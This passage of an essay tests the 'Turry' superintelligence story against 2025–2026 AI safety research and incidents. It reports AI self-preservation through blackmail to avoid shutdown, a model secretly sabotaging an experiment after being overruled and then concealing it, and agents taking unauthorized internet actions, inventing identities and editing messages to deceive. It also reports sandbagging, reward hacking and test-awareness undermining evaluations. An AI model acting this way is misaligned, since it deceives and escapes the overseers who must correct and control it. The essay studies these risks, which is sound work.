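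Members of the reading group made the related point that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our brains but very little of our technology, so much of humanity's power must come from knowledge built up over generations. This counts against the idea that raw intelligence is enough, but it is a weaker objection to Turry's story than it might seem, since she can read what those generations wrote down. She can't read the results of experiments that nobody has done, though, and her plan depends on nanotechnology that has not been built.

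Drexler's remark about zombies was about gray goo, not Turry. Wait But Why calculates that if gray goo nanobots each contained a million carbon atoms and copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would use up all the carbon in living things after about 130 doublings, or around three and a half hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if such a nanobot can exist and find enough energy to keep copying itself. Turry's nanobots are a deliberate weapon rather than an accident, but they too have to copy themselves all over the planet. Kurzweil expected technology this advanced by the 2020s, but Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero nanotechnologists" would agree.

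Defenders can drop the nanobots from the argument and say that a superintelligence would find some other weapon. This reply is reasonable, since the argument requires only that one of the superintelligence's plans would work. But it also makes the claim harder to test, because critics can't examine a weapon that nobody has described.

### How can anyone know what she would do?

Urban warns that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do, which is hard to reconcile with a story that describes what one does, down to the gas it uses to kill people. If he meant the warning literally, he also couldn't claim that almost any AI will turn out Unfriendly.

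The best reply is that people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing any of the grandmaster's moves in advance. Bostrom says a superintelligence's behavior can be predicted from the goal its designers successfully gave it, from the human mind it was copied from (if it was copied from one), or from the instrumental goals that most agents share. Turry's makers did give her a goal that she keeps, so we can predict that she will try to write very many notes. On this reading, the gas and the nanobots are only examples of how she might do it. But the beginner knows that the grandmaster is trying to win. When nobody knows a machine's goal, the prediction depends on instrumental convergence, which Gallow and Thorstad dispute.

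### Is a story evidence?

In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), the blogger Jeff Kaufman collected five examples of how superintelligence might go wrong, including the whole Turry story. He had never seen one that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and wrote that they all "just seem kind of silly". Each prompts readers to ask why anyone would build such a thing, or why they wouldn't do something obvious to stop it. He thought a better example would help, because critics are less willing to engage with a silly one.

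Urban tries to answer such questions within the story, with pressure from competitors and hidden copies of Turry. These answers make the story easier to believe, but each one is another thing that has to happen. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is alone.

People often get this wrong. In an experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a politically active woman named Linda. Many people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited the experiment in his 2025 critique of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems improve rapidly and replace humanity. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction that persuaded through narrative techniques. He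 supposed that it depended on eight independent developments and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05<sup>8</sup>, or about 1 in 26 billion.

That number is much less informative than it looks, because Marcus chose the 5% for illustration and the steps aren't really independent. A machine that can do AI research brilliantly is also more likely to manage the later steps. He also expected AI agents to remain little more than demos for years, which has already proved wrong. His point about vivid stories still holds, but a low probability for one scenario doesn't mean a low probability for every route to the same outcome.

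The same distinction applies to Turry. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions her story depends on has an 80% chance of being true of some future machine, given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true would then be about a third, which would be an alarming risk. The chance that the machine would write marketing cards, ask for casual English, spend an hour online and release its gas a month later would still be close to zero. A version without those details would be far more likely to come true, but it would give a reader like Kaufman much less to picture.

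## How does Turry compare with AI systems built since 2015?

Current AI systems resemble Turry in some ways. In tests they have deceived people to finish a task, and companies routinely connect them to the internet. But nobody programs a final goal into them as Robotica does with Turry, and their abilities have grown through years of public releases, whereas Turry's grew in one hidden leap. No system has been able to take over the world, so whether one with that ability would try to is untested.

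### Does anyone program the goal?

Turry has a written goal and a rating for each card, and Urban treats these as one thing. To explain what drives her, he writes on Wait But Why that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be", just as a GPS's goal is to find efficient routes.

But the ratings differ from the written goal, because a card earns GOOD for looking enough like the engineers' samples, no matter how many other cards Turry writes. A machine that learned its goal from the ratings alone might learn to pursue neat handwriting, photos that match the samples, or the word GOOD itself. While it could only write cards, it would behave the same way with any of these goals, and the engineers couldn't tell which one it had learned. Once it could do more, a machine pursuing matching photos might photograph the samples themselves, and one pursuing the word GOOD might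 tamper with the rating software.

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, get whatever goals they have from training. A model is a huge set of numbers that turns a passage of text into a probability for each possible next word. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The usual penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The penalty is about 2.3 if *p* was 10% and about 0.1 if *p* was 90%, and it doesn't measure whether the model helps anyone.

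The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and has it produce its own. People or automatic checks score these, and the developer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step, called reinforcement learning, is much like Turry's ratings. Companies also give the model written instructions in plain English before it starts work, and these are the closest thing to Turry's written goal. But a model follows such instructions only because training has made it likely to, and no line of code guarantees that it will.

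A model can therefore learn something other than what its developers wanted. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues are sceptical of many claims about dangerous AI behavior but accept that researchers have documented this problem many times. Some systems find a way to score well without doing what the designers intended. Others learn a goal that happened to fit the training examples and pursue it in situations where it no longer fits.

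The same distinction lies behind a dispute about what the paperclip maximizer means. According to a historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, many people took the example to be about a machine whose makers told it to make paperclips. On that reading the mistake was in the instruction, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky has since said that the intended lesson was about inner alignment. In his version, the makers give the machine some other goal, and it ends up pursuing something that looks completely arbitrary to them. The page now uses tiny "squiggles" instead of paperclips, since nobody would mistake squiggles for something the makers had asked for.

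The page's edit history on LessWrong, a related site, gives some reason for caution about this correction. One version credited Bostrom's 2003 paper with the first description of the example, a later one credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and a still later one credited a mailing list post by Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's published version, programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, so its readers had good reason to think the example was about badly chosen goals.

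Turry fits the reading that Yudkowsky rejects, since she wants exactly what her makers typed. This makes her story easy to follow, but it suggests that a better-worded goal might have saved everyone. Careful wording isn't enough if a machine can learn a goal other than the one it was given.

### Have real models behaved like Turry?

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put models from many developers into simulated jobs with fictional dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, a model working as a company's assistant learns from an email that an employee is having an affair, and can use this to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's later account of trying to fix the problem. In other scenarios, models could commit corporate espionage or murder.

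This looks a lot like Turry's reasoning, because a model that is switched off can't finish its work. But Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought such scenarios were too contrived to show how models would behave elsewhere. They pointed out that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of meeting its goal, as Anthropic's own supplementary material acknowledged. They compared the research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that a chimp called Nim could form sentences, but he found from the recordings that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs.

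They also argued that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, and the model sometimes keeps going. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. They said a model that is only following one of two conflicting instructions is much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals of its own.

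As a criticism of the experiments this is fair, but it is less reassuring about Turry, who is only following an instruction too.

Anthropic later investigated two possible causes of the blackmail: its reinforcement learning had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the model had picked it up in pretraining and later training had failed to remove it. It concluded that the second was largely responsible. In a post quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

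A model trained to predict human writing can learn to imitate a villain without anyone programming or rewarding it to do so. Urban didn't anticipate this when he dismissed the evil machines in films. Turry's story is also on the internet, though nobody has shown that this particular story has had any effect.

Turry's makers never try to give her any values, whereas Anthropic has tried to reduce misbehavior in its models partly by teaching them values. Training a model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly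 on the blackmail test.

A perfect score may be weaker evidence of good behavior than it seems. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to publish full results for these scenarios. The model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust its behavior to be representative. A model can recognize an implausible scenario without being a schemer, but, as with GPT-4o's reply to Thorstad, good behavior in a test can't rule out scheming.

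Newer models still misbehave in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent, and the team has overruled the objection. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Of the 11 other models compared, only one interfered secretly, in a single run, but many interfered openly without permission. The researchers warn that they were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario to particular models, so these rates don't rank the models fairly.

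Gemini said in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Turry would have behaved well if it suspected a test, but Gemini interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs, and in four of the other eight. Gemini also seems to have acted on an ethical objection. Urban warns about a machine with no moral code, but a machine that acts on its own moral judgment against its makers' decisions could be hard to control too.

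In July 2026 something similar happened to real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in which AI agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own, had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, 17 were by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The person who had to approve the code refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

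AISI concluded that the agent deceived people to complete its task, though nobody had told it to. This is the behavior the Turry story warns about, and Summerfield's objection to invented temptations applies less well here. The conditions were still unusual. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied there was no legitimate solution. Other runs went wrong even though the agent had what it needed. AISI also couldn't tell how far the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real.

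Experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what this meant. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," said the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was more worried about people deliberately giving capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company, Apollo Research, studies scheming by AI, stressed that agents from several developers kept choosing methods their operators hadn't authorized. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

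Both experts can be right. The agent had a task that encouraged rule-breaking, and it broke rules its operators cared about. The evidence supports Urban's claim that a system can harm people while pursuing a goal without hating them. It doesn't show that such a system would seek unlimited power, and Mythos 5 was trying to finish a challenge that had an end.

### Is the progress hidden?

Robotica's staff never notice Turry's takeoff, whereas real developers and outside researchers test models constantly. One of the best-known measures is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time.

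In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that public models were improving rapidly at abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities were getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's original chart had shown time horizons doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year. The new version adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This growth is very fast, but anyone can follow the trend, and it has no sudden jump like Turry's.

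The exact figures are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data using a different method to estimate how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A long time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person could do in that time. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with what companies had measured in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Turry is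 good at everything at once, whereas real models have improved unevenly.

AI's growing role in AI research makes the contrast with Turry less comforting. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. Depending on the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing over the next year.

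Turry works on her own code, and AI that speeds up AI research is an early form of the same self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement, with AI doing the research itself, less than a year away. He also listed ways this could be wrong. Such a takeoff would still differ from Turry's because it would happen inside a large company whose researchers were measuring it.

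In the story, Turry deceives the company, but in 2026 Anthropic knew more about how much AI was speeding up its research than it told the public. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up the research, but not yet by a factor of two. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacked most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had removed it. Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version described a true figure above two as plausible.

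Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be put into use if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. The model did worse than it could have, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This resembles, on a small scale, how Turry "played dumb" to hide her abilities from the company, but the researchers had given the model the reason to do it. Nobody has shown a model concealing a large leap in ability for weeks, though a model that succeeded would be hard to detect.

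### Would a company connect Turry today?

In the story, Robotica's staff break an industry-wide rule against connecting AI systems to the internet because they fear competitors. Real companies have no such general rule. Agents need the internet for much of their work, and AISI described open access as common practice even in tests of dangerous abilities. After the July incident, AISI decided that its staff must justify such access each time.

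AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Robotica's staff make the same error when they assume that Turry is still far below human intelligence. Competition can't explain AISI's mistake, because AISI doesn't sell AI. Turry is online for an hour, whereas the agents' unauthorized activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped the tests within an hour.

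Other cases in 2026 involved the companies themselves. Scientific American reported that Meta had mistakenly given a model internet access during a test, and that the model then exploited a weakness at another company. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment without anyone giving them access. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said these failures all involved a lack of monitoring. That may be a more useful lesson than Robotica's, since a ban on internet access is no longer realistic for systems people use to work online.

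Agents have also caused trouble outside tests. Lynch and colleagues mention one that proposed a change to matplotlib, which is widely used software. When a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

The effect of competition is harder to measure. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Two months later, AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company that wants everyone to slow down may still fear doing so alone, much as Robotica's staff fear that a rival will finish first. Anthropic also said it had removed evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, so competition limited what outsiders could check.

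But companies also lose money when their products misbehave. Hobbhahn said that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent the kind of behavior AISI saw, and "they still can't do it". If he is right, Robotica's haste is only part of the problem, because even a patient company with no rivals might not know how to make Turry safe.
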